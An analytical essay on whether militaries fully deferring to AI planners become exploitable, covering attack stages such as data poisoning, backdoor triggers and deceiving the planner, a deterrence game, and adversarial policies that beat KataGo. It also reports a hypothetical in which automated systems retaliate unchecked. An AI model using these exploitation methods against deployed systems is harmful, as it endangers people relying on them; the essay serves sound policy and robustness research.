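# How militaries that fully defer to AI strategic planners could be exploited

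## What it means to defer fully to an AI planner

An AI planner is an AI system that assesses a military situation and proposes strategic or operational plans. A military practices full deference when its commanders always adopt the planner's recommendation, even if a human formally signs the order. A common argument is that once AI systems plan wars better than people do, rivalry will push every military into full deference. The main objection is that this would make a military easier to exploit, because opponents can try to predict the planner, deceive it, corrupt its data, or lead it into situations unlike any in its training. Judging that objection requires a rough understanding of what military planning involves, how much of it software already does, and how full deference would work inside a headquarters.

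### The work of a planning staff

Commanders of large forces mostly rely on a staff to write their plans. The staff is divided into sections; in a US joint headquarters, J2 handles intelligence, J3 current operations and J5 future plans. The staff first works out what the higher command wants, what forces are available, and what the enemy has and will probably do, a step US planners call mission analysis. It then drafts several possible plans, called courses of action, and plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses. It compares them on risk, speed and expected losses, and recommends one. The commander accepts the recommendation, changes it or sends the staff back to work, and the staff turns the decision into orders.

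Military planning happens at several levels at once. Tactical planning concerns single fights, operational planning concerns campaigns, and strategic planning concerns what the war is for, what resources to spend on it and when to stop. A decision support system is software that gives commanders assessments or options but leaves the decision to them. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) places much of the demand for these systems at the operational level, where commanders must combine a great deal of information quickly.

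AI now has some part in nearly all of these steps. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the US military has reportedly used AI in Iran to recommend, locate and rank targets, assess whether striking them is legal, and simulate battlefield scenarios. Setting the objective remains the most human step, but buyers are interested in AI help there too. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for systems that would forecast social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Others were for help allocating resources and setting military objectives. A request shows only what a buyer wants, and most of these had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were experiments.

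### Where things stand in late 2026

The system with the longest public record is Maven Smart System, a platform from the US company Palantir that combines satellite imagery, drone and sensor data and other intelligence into one picture for commanders. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that one Pentagon official put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days and another said the number of users had doubled since January. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (The Washington Institute, 2026) describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as an additional reasoning layer within Maven. It also cites the US regional commander's statement that AI had cut some processes from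 hours or days to seconds.

Planning a war takes more than finding targets, though. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the systems generate as many potential high-value targets as possible but aren't built to assess whether more strikes bring victory. By July the regional commander was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers.

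Thunderforge comes closer to actual planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, runs the project with contractors including Scale AI. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* quotes its aim of providing "AI-assisted planning capabilities, decision support tools, and automated workflows." The US commands for the Pacific and Europe use it. The most widely repeated figure, a 36% gain in speed, covers only mission analysis, which is one step of planning. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book, says that planning teams finished this step 36% faster in a test by an unnamed research organization, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Scale AI's advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the figure to "strategic and operational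 planning time" as a whole.

China showed its own system in early August 2026. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) describes software that helps commanders prioritize targets and allocate resources. *Chiny przyspieszyły najtrudniejszą część wojny* (Łysoń, 2026), citing Chinese state television, reports that the air force designed the system for exercises with hundreds of targets, dozens of formations and more than 100 tactical units, and that it assigns tasks, helps choose weapons and sequences the waves of an attack. A human still makes the decision. Important details are missing, including whether the software relies on machine learning or older optimization methods, how often officers have to correct its plans, and how well it works against an enemy trying to fool it.

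As far as outsiders can tell, no military defers fully to an AI planner at the strategic level, so the subject is partly a forecast. Official statements on both sides of the Pacific affirm human control, and the Chinese ones have become more frequent. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the PLA's official newspaper for articles insisting that commanders have the last word in operations that use AI. There were 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, and their number grew faster than the newspaper's coverage of AI in general. Lim cautions that a keyword count shows the position the institution has committed itself to, but can't show what officers believe or do.

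### A scale of deference

Deference comes in degrees. At the low end, the AI planner is one adviser among several. The staff and the AI each draft courses of action, and the commander weighs them. Further up, the AI's plan becomes the default. The commander can reject it and occasionally does, but only rejecting it requires an explanation and causes a delay. Under full deference, whatever the planner recommends becomes the order.

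Under full deference, the commander's order always matches the planner's recommendation, so an opponent who can work out the recommendation also knows the order. With less deference, the order also depends on other things, such as what the commander has heard from allies or an argument with the intelligence chief that morning, and an opponent has to guess at those too.

Deference can also be partial, as when a commander chooses freely among three courses of action that the AI proposes. The commander decides which one to use but defers completely to the AI on what the options are. An opponent who could reproduce the planner's output would know that the plan was one of those three, but not which one.

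This scale differs from the more familiar division of systems into human-in-the-loop (a person must approve each action), human-on-the-loop (a person watches and can intervene) and human-out-of-the-loop. Those labels describe who may stop the machine, while deference concerns how often anyone does and on what grounds. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a promotional video in which a strike system from the Chinese arms maker Norinco does almost everything autonomously except give the command to fire. That arrangement puts a human in the loop, but whether it also amounts to full deference for those strikes depends on whether the person giving the command ever withholds it.

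### Why a signature is weak evidence of judgment

A signed order doesn't show whether the commander deferred fully to the planner. The commander may have studied the plan, compared it with other information, and been prepared to refuse a bad one, or may have been willing to sign anything the system produced. These two commanders act differently only when the planner is wrong, so until then their paperwork looks the same. Even a low rate of refusals doesn't distinguish them, because a careful commander with an excellent planner would also seldom refuse.

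The short time for review is one reason to suspect the second history. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although that isn't the time each reviewer had, because many teams work in parallel and staffs prepare target lists long before a war. Still, Feldstein told O'Connor that the time operators get to review the intelligence behind a target is "exceedingly small." Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 likewise warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). On the war's first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is unclear how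 much each contributed.

Even a reviewer with enough time must usually rely on material the system supplied. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that decision support systems shape a decision before the human considers it, by determining which options appear and how much confidence is attached to each. They also point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but leaves out decision support systems, based on what they call a flawed presumption that such tools preserve human judgment.

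The reviewer also has to be skilled enough to challenge the AI's plan. According to the CSET researchers who studied the Chinese procurement requests, the PLA sees decision support as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Lim adds that purges have removed five of the six members Xi Jinping appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Officers whose weaknesses a machine is meant to make up for are probably not well placed to overrule it.

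### From sensor to order

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a worked example of AI-assisted strike planning. Analysts ask a system to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and nearby civilians' social media posts about unusual movement, and returns a ranked list of targets with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft or launchers with munitions. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options using only forces already in position, and the system offers a revised plan with a larger blast radius. An officer, the authorizing commander and a military lawyer then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added risk to civilians.

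Before those three people confer, the question has already passed through many other people and machines. Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI redistributes thinking across a network of people, data, models, interfaces and institutions. An opponent can try to compromise any part of that network.

| Stage | What an opponent could do there |
|---|---|
| Training the model, perhaps years earlier | Corrupt the training data, or tamper with the model so that a chosen trigger sets off hidden behavior |
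| Sensors observing the battlefield | Set out decoys, fake radio traffic, move forces where satellites will see them |
| Documents, news and databases that the system consults | Publish or plant false material for it to collect |
| The model producing a plan | Use a copy or approximation to predict the plan; create situations unlike the training data |
| The commander's review | Force the pace, so that nobody has time to check |
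| The order going out to units | Jam or cut the links |

A strategic planner would be more exposed in the third row than a targeting system is, because software that forecasts political tension uses news and social media posts, which anyone can write, including the other side. Early interference is also hard to detect later. The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) notes that people who rely on a system with poisoned data may never come across the original manipulation, only its effects in a search result or a recommendation. Łysoń says that the Chinese strike planner, if given the wrong position for a radar, could very quickly produce an excellent plan based on a false assumption.

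The militaries concerned are already familiar with all of this. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) discusses data corruption as a military strategy in its own right, and Chinese doctrine already calls for paralyzing an enemy by striking its sensors, networks and command systems. Headquarters without any AI have the same kinds of weakness, since human staffs also read false reports and fall for decoys. But full deference removes the one stage in the table where somebody might notice that a plan makes no sense and stop it.

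### Some terms from game theory

Arguments about deference use a few terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A dominant strategy is better for a player than every alternative, whatever the opponent does. A best response is the choice that does best against a particular strategy of the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to a player who always throws rock, but there is no dominant strategy because every throw loses to another.

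A system's average-case performance, which is how well it does against typical opponents, can be far better than its worst-case performance, which is how well it does against an opponent who seeks out its weaknesses. Suppose that people throw scissors 40% of the time and rock and paper 30% each, and that a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A machine that always throws rock wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average of +0.1 per round. A machine that throws at random averages 0, so the rock machine would rank higher in a tournament against ordinary people. But an opponent who has worked out that the rock machine always throws rock can beat it in every round, for an average of −1, while the random machine still averages 0.

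## The argument that rivalry forces militaries to defer

A commander may think it dangerous to let software plan a war and still decide that refusing is worse, because the enemy might not refuse. If an AI planner produces better plans than any human staff, a military that keeps overruling its planner will tend to lose to one that doesn't, so each side stops overruling. Both end up worse off, because neither gains an advantage and both take on whatever risks come with handing over the decision. This kind of competition, in which each side drops a safeguard to keep up with the other, is called a race to the bottom.

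### Three versions of the argument

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) presents the argument partly as a story. Military officials give AI systems intelligence about an opponent's weapons and strategy and ask for the most promising plan. The systems' plans are reliably better than the officials' own, so the systems gain influence. Then a new weapon cuts the warning time before an attack, and the officials, afraid of responding too late, hand over control of retaliation as well. They would prefer that every country automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to hold back. Eventually one system wrongly detects an attack and retaliates, the other side's systems respond, and the war ends before anyone understands how it started.

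Hendrycks and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which leaders believe that making weapons more autonomous carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, possibly ending in extinction, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If the weapons removed the risk of defeat entirely, a leader weighing expected losses would accept them unless extinction seemed at least about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10 = 9.9). In peacetime, most people would probably put the ratio far higher. But as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, people fighting a war often see it as a struggle for existence, and for them the ratio may be close to one.

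The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes a more gradual route. A commander whose enemy has AI-enhanced command and control gets an AI adviser too. Its advice is repeatedly good, although the commander understands little of how the system produces it, and eventually the human's job is to click "yes, go ahead." In this scenario, full deference could develop out of a long run of good advice without anyone deciding on it. Aguirre thinks competitors in every field will hand over control this way because they would fall behind otherwise, and he sees an early form of this in students and programmers who use AI because others do.

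Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is more concerned with speed. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) discusses what some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity," the point at which combat moves faster than people can make decisions. American writers call a similar scenario "hyperwar." Scharre also quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help humans, and the Terminators turn out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad."

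Work's question applies even if the machines don't decide well. A quick, mediocre decision can beat a better one that comes too late to carry out, as when a missile is seconds away from a ship. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre applies the same reasoning to drone swarms. A swarm changes its attack faster than human defenders can follow, so the defenders automate too, and people who can no longer supervise everything the machines do are "forced to trust" them.

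### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on four premises:

- AI systems plan better than human staffs, or at least faster.
- The advantage is large enough to affect who wins.
- Rivals can adopt the same kind of system, and neither side can be sure that the other is holding back.
- The side that defers keeps the gains, while both sides bear the dangers.

The public evidence that AI plans better is still thin. The best-known figure for planning software, the 36% gain described earlier, is for speed on a single step. The premise about rivals has more support, since the United States and China are both building such systems and would find it hard to check on each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem of checking AI with that of checking nuclear weapons. A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile,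 the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement exists for AI.

A treaty against full deference would be even harder to verify. Inspectors could perhaps count computers or read manuals, but they would need to know whether commanders are really prepared to reject a plan, and a signed order looks the same whether or not they are.

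### A game with two states

A small game with illustrative numbers shows how these premises produce the result. Two states each choose whether to defer fully to their AI planner or retain human judgment. A state that defers alone gains an advantage worth *a* = 4, and its rival loses 4. If both defer, the advantages cancel out. Each deferral also lowers both states' payoffs by *c* = 3, because it creates dangers such as an accidental escalation that nobody stops in time.

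| | State B retains judgment | State B defers |
|---|---|---|
| **State A retains judgment** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: 1 |
| **State A defers** | A: 1, B: −7 | A: −6, B: −6 |

A state that defers alone gets 4 − 3 = 1, and its rival gets −4 − 3 = −7. If both defer, each bears the danger from two deferrals and gets −6.

If State B retains human judgment, State A gets 1 by deferring and 0 by retaining. If B defers, A gets −6 by deferring and −7 by retaining. Deferring is better by 1 in both cases. In general, the difference is (*a* − *c*) − 0 in the first case and −2*c* − (−*a* − *c*) in the second, and both equal *a* − *c*. Deferring is therefore a dominant strategy whenever *a* > *c*. B is in the same position, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both states defer and get −6, although each would have got 0 if both had retained human judgment.

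This result depends on the states sharing the danger. Each deferral does 6 points of damage in total, but the state that defers bears only 3 of them. If it bore all 6, deferring would change its payoff by 4 − 6 = −2 whatever the rival did, and neither state would defer.

The result also changes if the danger is great enough. With *c* = 5, a state that defers alone gets −1, and retaining human judgment becomes the dominant strategy. Aguirre sees a precedent in the late Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union realized that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered nuclear attack disastrous for the attacker. In the game, this amounts to both governments raising their estimate of *c*, and major arms reduction agreements followed.

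Leaders act on their estimates of *a* and *c*, and both estimates may be wrong. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that people often overestimate what AI can do, and gave the example of fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Scharre also pointed out that countries can count each other's tanks and aircraft but can't easily compare algorithms. A state could defer because it overrates its own planner or its rival's.

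Other researchers have described military AI in much the same way. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,535 scenarios for testing how language models behave in such games. In one, a defense minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their deployment while a rival faces the same choice, and the outcomes rank in the same order as in the table above. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit, so an AI planner's advice on whether to join the race might depend on who supplied it. However, a language model wrote the scenarios to fit particular games, so they aren't evidence that real militaries face a Prisoner's Dilemma. When Cobben and colleagues sorted 604 AI risks involving several competing parties, the average risk plausibly fitted three of their six games.

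One alternative is the Stag Hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. A small change to the payoffs produces this game. If getting ahead is worth only 2 but falling behind is still worth −4, a state that defers alone gets 2 − 3 = −1, worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. But if its rival defers, it still does better by deferring too (−6 against −7). States that fear falling behind more than they want to get ahead could avoid the race if they could reassure each other, which again raises the problem of verification.

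### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre worried about the pressure to automate but argued in 2021 that military AI competition was not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more rivals of roughly comparable strength to raise military spending abnormally fast, at the same time and because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 to 25%. The United States spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its defense budget. Scharre repeated the point to Rodriguez in 2025, putting AI at roughly 1% of the budget and calling the contest an "adoption competition."

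The US figures have since grown a great deal. The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, $58.5 billion of that was for AI and joint command and control. The $58.5 billion is about 4% of the total and includes $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal." The comparison with 2020 is rough because the newer category covers command networks as well as AI research, but a nearly twelvefold increase is probably too large for the change in definition to explain.

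Spending on autonomous weapons would grow even faster. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Defense Autonomous Working Group's budget would go from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year, apparently the largest such increase for any defense program or office. By comparison, the whole request was 42% larger than the previous year's budget.

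Congress still had to approve the requested funding, though. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) places $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" in a $350 billion portion outside the regular defense bill. The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise lists drones and AI among that portion's priorities. The administration was counting on Congress to pass the $350 billion through reconciliation, a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

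In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) wrote in July that leading Republican appropriators opposed the idea, and that a separate $87.6 billion emergency request had no dedicated money for AI software. The article acknowledges that Lackey's employer, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the US military and would benefit from such funding. According to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, their bill moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into regular spending, a figure that covers all purposes, not only AI.

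Even without the extra money, the Pentagon may prioritize autonomous weapons. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, on trading some "exquisite weapons" for cheap autonomous ones.

The claim that AI spending is too small to matter no longer fits the United States, but it is less clear whether there is an arms race in Wallace's sense. His definition requires similar growth in a rival country, which American budgets can't show, and requires that the rivalry cause the growth. Much of the US increase is for munitions, critical minerals and ships. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also puts the record regular budget at only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

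Whether the rivalry counts as an arms race has limited bearing on the argument about deference. A commander who stops questioning the planner's recommendations spends nothing extra, so two militaries could both move to full deference without changing their budgets. Scharre also accepts that the underlying pressure is real and calls it a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to become safer make others less safe. Still, Scharre advises governments against claiming that there is an AI arms race, because the claim may encourage rivals to cut corners on testing.

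### Whether speed matters in strategy

A more serious objection is that strategic decisions rarely need to be fast. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s because people can't react in time, but leaders deciding whether to invade a country or accept a ceasefire usually have longer. Scharre told Rodriguez that the shift to machine-speed war would probably take decades, and that working out how best to use a technology matters more than having it first. Logistics also slow physical war more than they slow cyberattacks. If an army needs 20 days to get into position, one more day of argument over the plan adds only 5% to the wait.

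The war in Iran gives this objection some support. AI helped US forces find and strike targets very quickly from the first day, yet the war went on for months, so faster targeting probably wasn't what the American campaign lacked.

This is a good reply to Work's question, which is about speed, but it mostly doesn't address the version of the argument about better plans. If an AI planner really is better than the commander, the main drawback of human judgment is that the commander will sometimes replace a good plan with a worse one, even with plenty of time to decide. In a slow campaign, a military could let its staff study every plan for a week and still find that it did better by approving them all.

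A few strategic decisions do have to be made in minutes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning to superiors, who might have ordered a nuclear counterstrike. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and correctly judged the warning a false alarm. The pressure to automate is strongest when decisions are this urgent, but that is also when it is most important to have a person present who might doubt the machine.

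### Whether militaries respond to the pressure

The game treats each state as a single player that does whatever serves its interests best, but real militaries move much more slowly. Scharre notes that they want dependable systems and control over their own forces, both of which are reasons not to hand decisions to software. In the CNAS essay, Scharre blames slow AI adoption on bureaucracy, lengthy purchasing procedures and military cultures that resist change. "Forces" therefore overstates the effect of rivalry, at least in peacetime.

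Slow organizations can still be careless. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, so the program cut corners without pressure from a rival.

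Political leaders can also order militaries to move faster. Lackey describes two directives from June 2026 in which President Trump ordered faster AI adoption, one for the whole government and one for national security agencies. A war could also end the hesitation quickly because, as Scharre told Rodriguez, what works on the battlefield ultimately decides how militaries change. If all sides adopt AI slowly, the effect for a while is much like mutual restraint, but no agreement keeps it in place once one side speeds up.

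### The advantage against an opponent who adapts

The game also assumes that *a* stays at 4 whatever the rival does. A military would normally estimate its planner's advantage from exercises, simulations and past wars, which mostly show how well the planner does against typical opponents. Once a rival knows that the other side always follows its planner, it has a strong reason to look for situations in which the planner does badly, much as an opponent could figure out the machine that always throws rock.

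In a 2026 essay, Scharre describes people being forced to trust AI, but also warns that enemies could corrupt the AI or the information it relies on. If such methods pushed *a* below *c*, deferring would no longer be the dominant strategy. The case for full deference therefore holds only if planning better on average still gives a military an advantage against an opponent who adapts to its planner.

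## Why a superhuman player can still be beaten

A player can beat almost everyone and still lose to one opponent who has studied it. Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how much worse a strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent that plays best against it. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

The definition is simplest in a zero-sum game, where whatever one side wins the other loses. Write *u*(*s*, *t*) for a player's expected payoff when it uses strategy *s* and its opponent uses *t*, and *v* for the payoff that an equilibrium strategy guarantees. The exploitability of *s* is then

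*v* − min *u*(*s*, *t*),

where the minimum runs over every strategy *t* the opponent could use. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use an equivalent formula and point out the price of safety. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, but it also passes up most of the extra profit that a bolder strategy could take from a weak opponent.

### Guarding two passes

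Suppose a defender can block only one of two mountain passes, and blocks the northern one with probability *p*. The defender scores +1 for meeting the attack and −1 for missing it, and the attacker scores the opposite. If the attack comes through the north, the defender expects *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. If it comes through the south, the defender expects 1 − 2*p*. An attacker who knows *p* picks the pass less likely to be blocked, so the defender's expected score is 1 − 2·max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

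| Probability of guarding the north | Defender's expected result | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the defender decides by a fair coin toss (*p* = 0.5), the attacker gains nothing from knowing exactly how the defender decides, because the attacker can't predict the result. The defender then has to hide only the result of the toss, rather than its whole way of thinking.

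Like the machine that always throws rock, though, a defender who always guards the north could have a better record than one who tosses a coin. If earlier attackers came through the north 70% of the time, the first defender would have averaged +0.4 and the second 0.

Full deference doesn't by itself push *p* to 1, because the planner could toss the coin. An opponent with a perfect copy of the software would then know the odds but not the order. Somebody has to build the planner to do this, though, since software that always recommends the highest-scoring course of action doesn't randomize. The commander also has to accept the result, because asking for another toss whenever the coin picks the less important pass moves *p* back toward 1.

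### When both sides can lose

War isn't zero-sum, because both sides can be worse off for having fought. This means a defender can be somewhat predictable without losing anything by it. Suppose the attacker in the example loses 3 instead of 1 when it runs into the defenders, and can stay at home for a payoff of 0. If *m* is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, an attack on the less guarded pass is worth *m* − 3(1 − *m*) = 4*m* − 3 to the attacker, which is positive only when *m* is above 0.75. A defender who guards the north 70% of the time therefore loses nothing, since the attacker does better by staying at home. At 80% the attack becomes worthwhile and the defender expects −0.6.

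So some predictability can be harmless when a failed attack would badly hurt the attacker. It can even be useful. A threat of retaliation deters a rival who is sure it will be carried out, and a promise to stop at a border reassures only a rival who believes it. A government would probably like its enemies to be able to predict what would make it fight, but not where its troops will be.

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. That guarantee doesn't hold in other games, which may also have several equilibria that leave the two sides with very different results. In these games, an opponent who miscalculates, or who cares more about hurting the other side than about its own losses, can do more damage than one who plays a best response.

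### The attack on KataGo

In the two-pass game, the defender loses by being predictable, even if it judges the passes flawlessly. In Go, by contrast, a perfect player could publish its strategy in advance without giving its opponent an advantage, because both players see the whole board and take turns. But Go has around 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to compute perfect play, so every real player makes mistakes somewhere. It was an open question whether a superhuman program's mistakes were bad enough, and easy enough to find, for an opponent to exploit.

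*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in "visits," the number of positions explored per move. With no search, KataGo played like a weak professional, and beyond about 128 visits it was superhuman.

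The team trained an adversarial policy, which is a way of playing designed to beat one particular AI rather than to play well in general. They froze KataGo so that it could no longer learn, then had a much smaller, untrained network play against it repeatedly. The small network learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. The team then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo was allowed.

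The attack required what the researchers call gray-box access. They could feed any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but they did not use the numbers inside the network. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had been trained on. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

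The researchers then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it found a quite different weakness. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is well above the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training this attacker took just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

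In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. The attacker first places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo's network badly misjudges ring-shaped groups, which are rare in ordinary play. For most of such a game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

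A human at KataGo's normal level would easily have seen the danger, and in one game the team analyzed, even somebody with a few months' experience might have found the saving move. Although the attacker beat KataGo, which could beat any professional, it was otherwise a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level.

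People could use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same server. Pelrine won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players reproduced the trick against several more top programs, including FineArt, whose code isn't public.

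KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts constantly practiced against it and used it to check their games. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before. A military planner could also have a weakness like this that years of good results in exercises don't reveal.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring trick was already under way. The attacker's win rate fell steadily, and in one test it won none of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, against the improved program. Its win rate rose back to 47% at 4,096 visits, with a slightly altered version of the same trick.

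Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined the problem more systematically. They expected Go to be a favorable case for defense, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and the weakness is simple enough to explain to a beginner. They tested three defenses:

- More of Wu's training on ring positions, in versions of KataGo from December 2023 and May 2024.
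- Nine rounds of an arms race, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.
- A new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's, in case the old design was to blame.

They then trained new attackers against each one.

| Defended program | New attacker's compute, as a share of the program's | Attacker's win rate |
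|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

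The 91% in the top row came from a new trick, the only one in the table that doesn't use some form of the ring. The attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from taking one back. The last figure is high because the transformer program had little training of its own and because the figure includes all the compute behind the original attacker. Adapting that attacker took less compute than training the program.

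None of the defenses held, but they had some effect. Each round of the arms race produced a program that beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, so a known attack was easy to defend against. The final program was also harder to beat when it searched deeply. The 5% attacker won only 4% of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits, and another new attacker's win rate in the same test dropped from 91% to 5%. Only the attacker that had been through all nine rounds did well against deep search.

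Hardening also seems to have made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original, unprotected KataGo from June 2022 beat the program hardened over nine rounds in 66% of games when both used the same amount of search. A military choosing between two such planners would see the safer one lose most of the exercises.

### Other games since

The Go results are two to four years old and concern one family of programs, so evidence from other systems matters. Samvelyan (2024) used an automated search to find weaknesses in TiZero, a leading program for simulated football, in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*. The search repeatedly rearranged the ball and players and saved the situations in which other programs would have done much better than TiZero.

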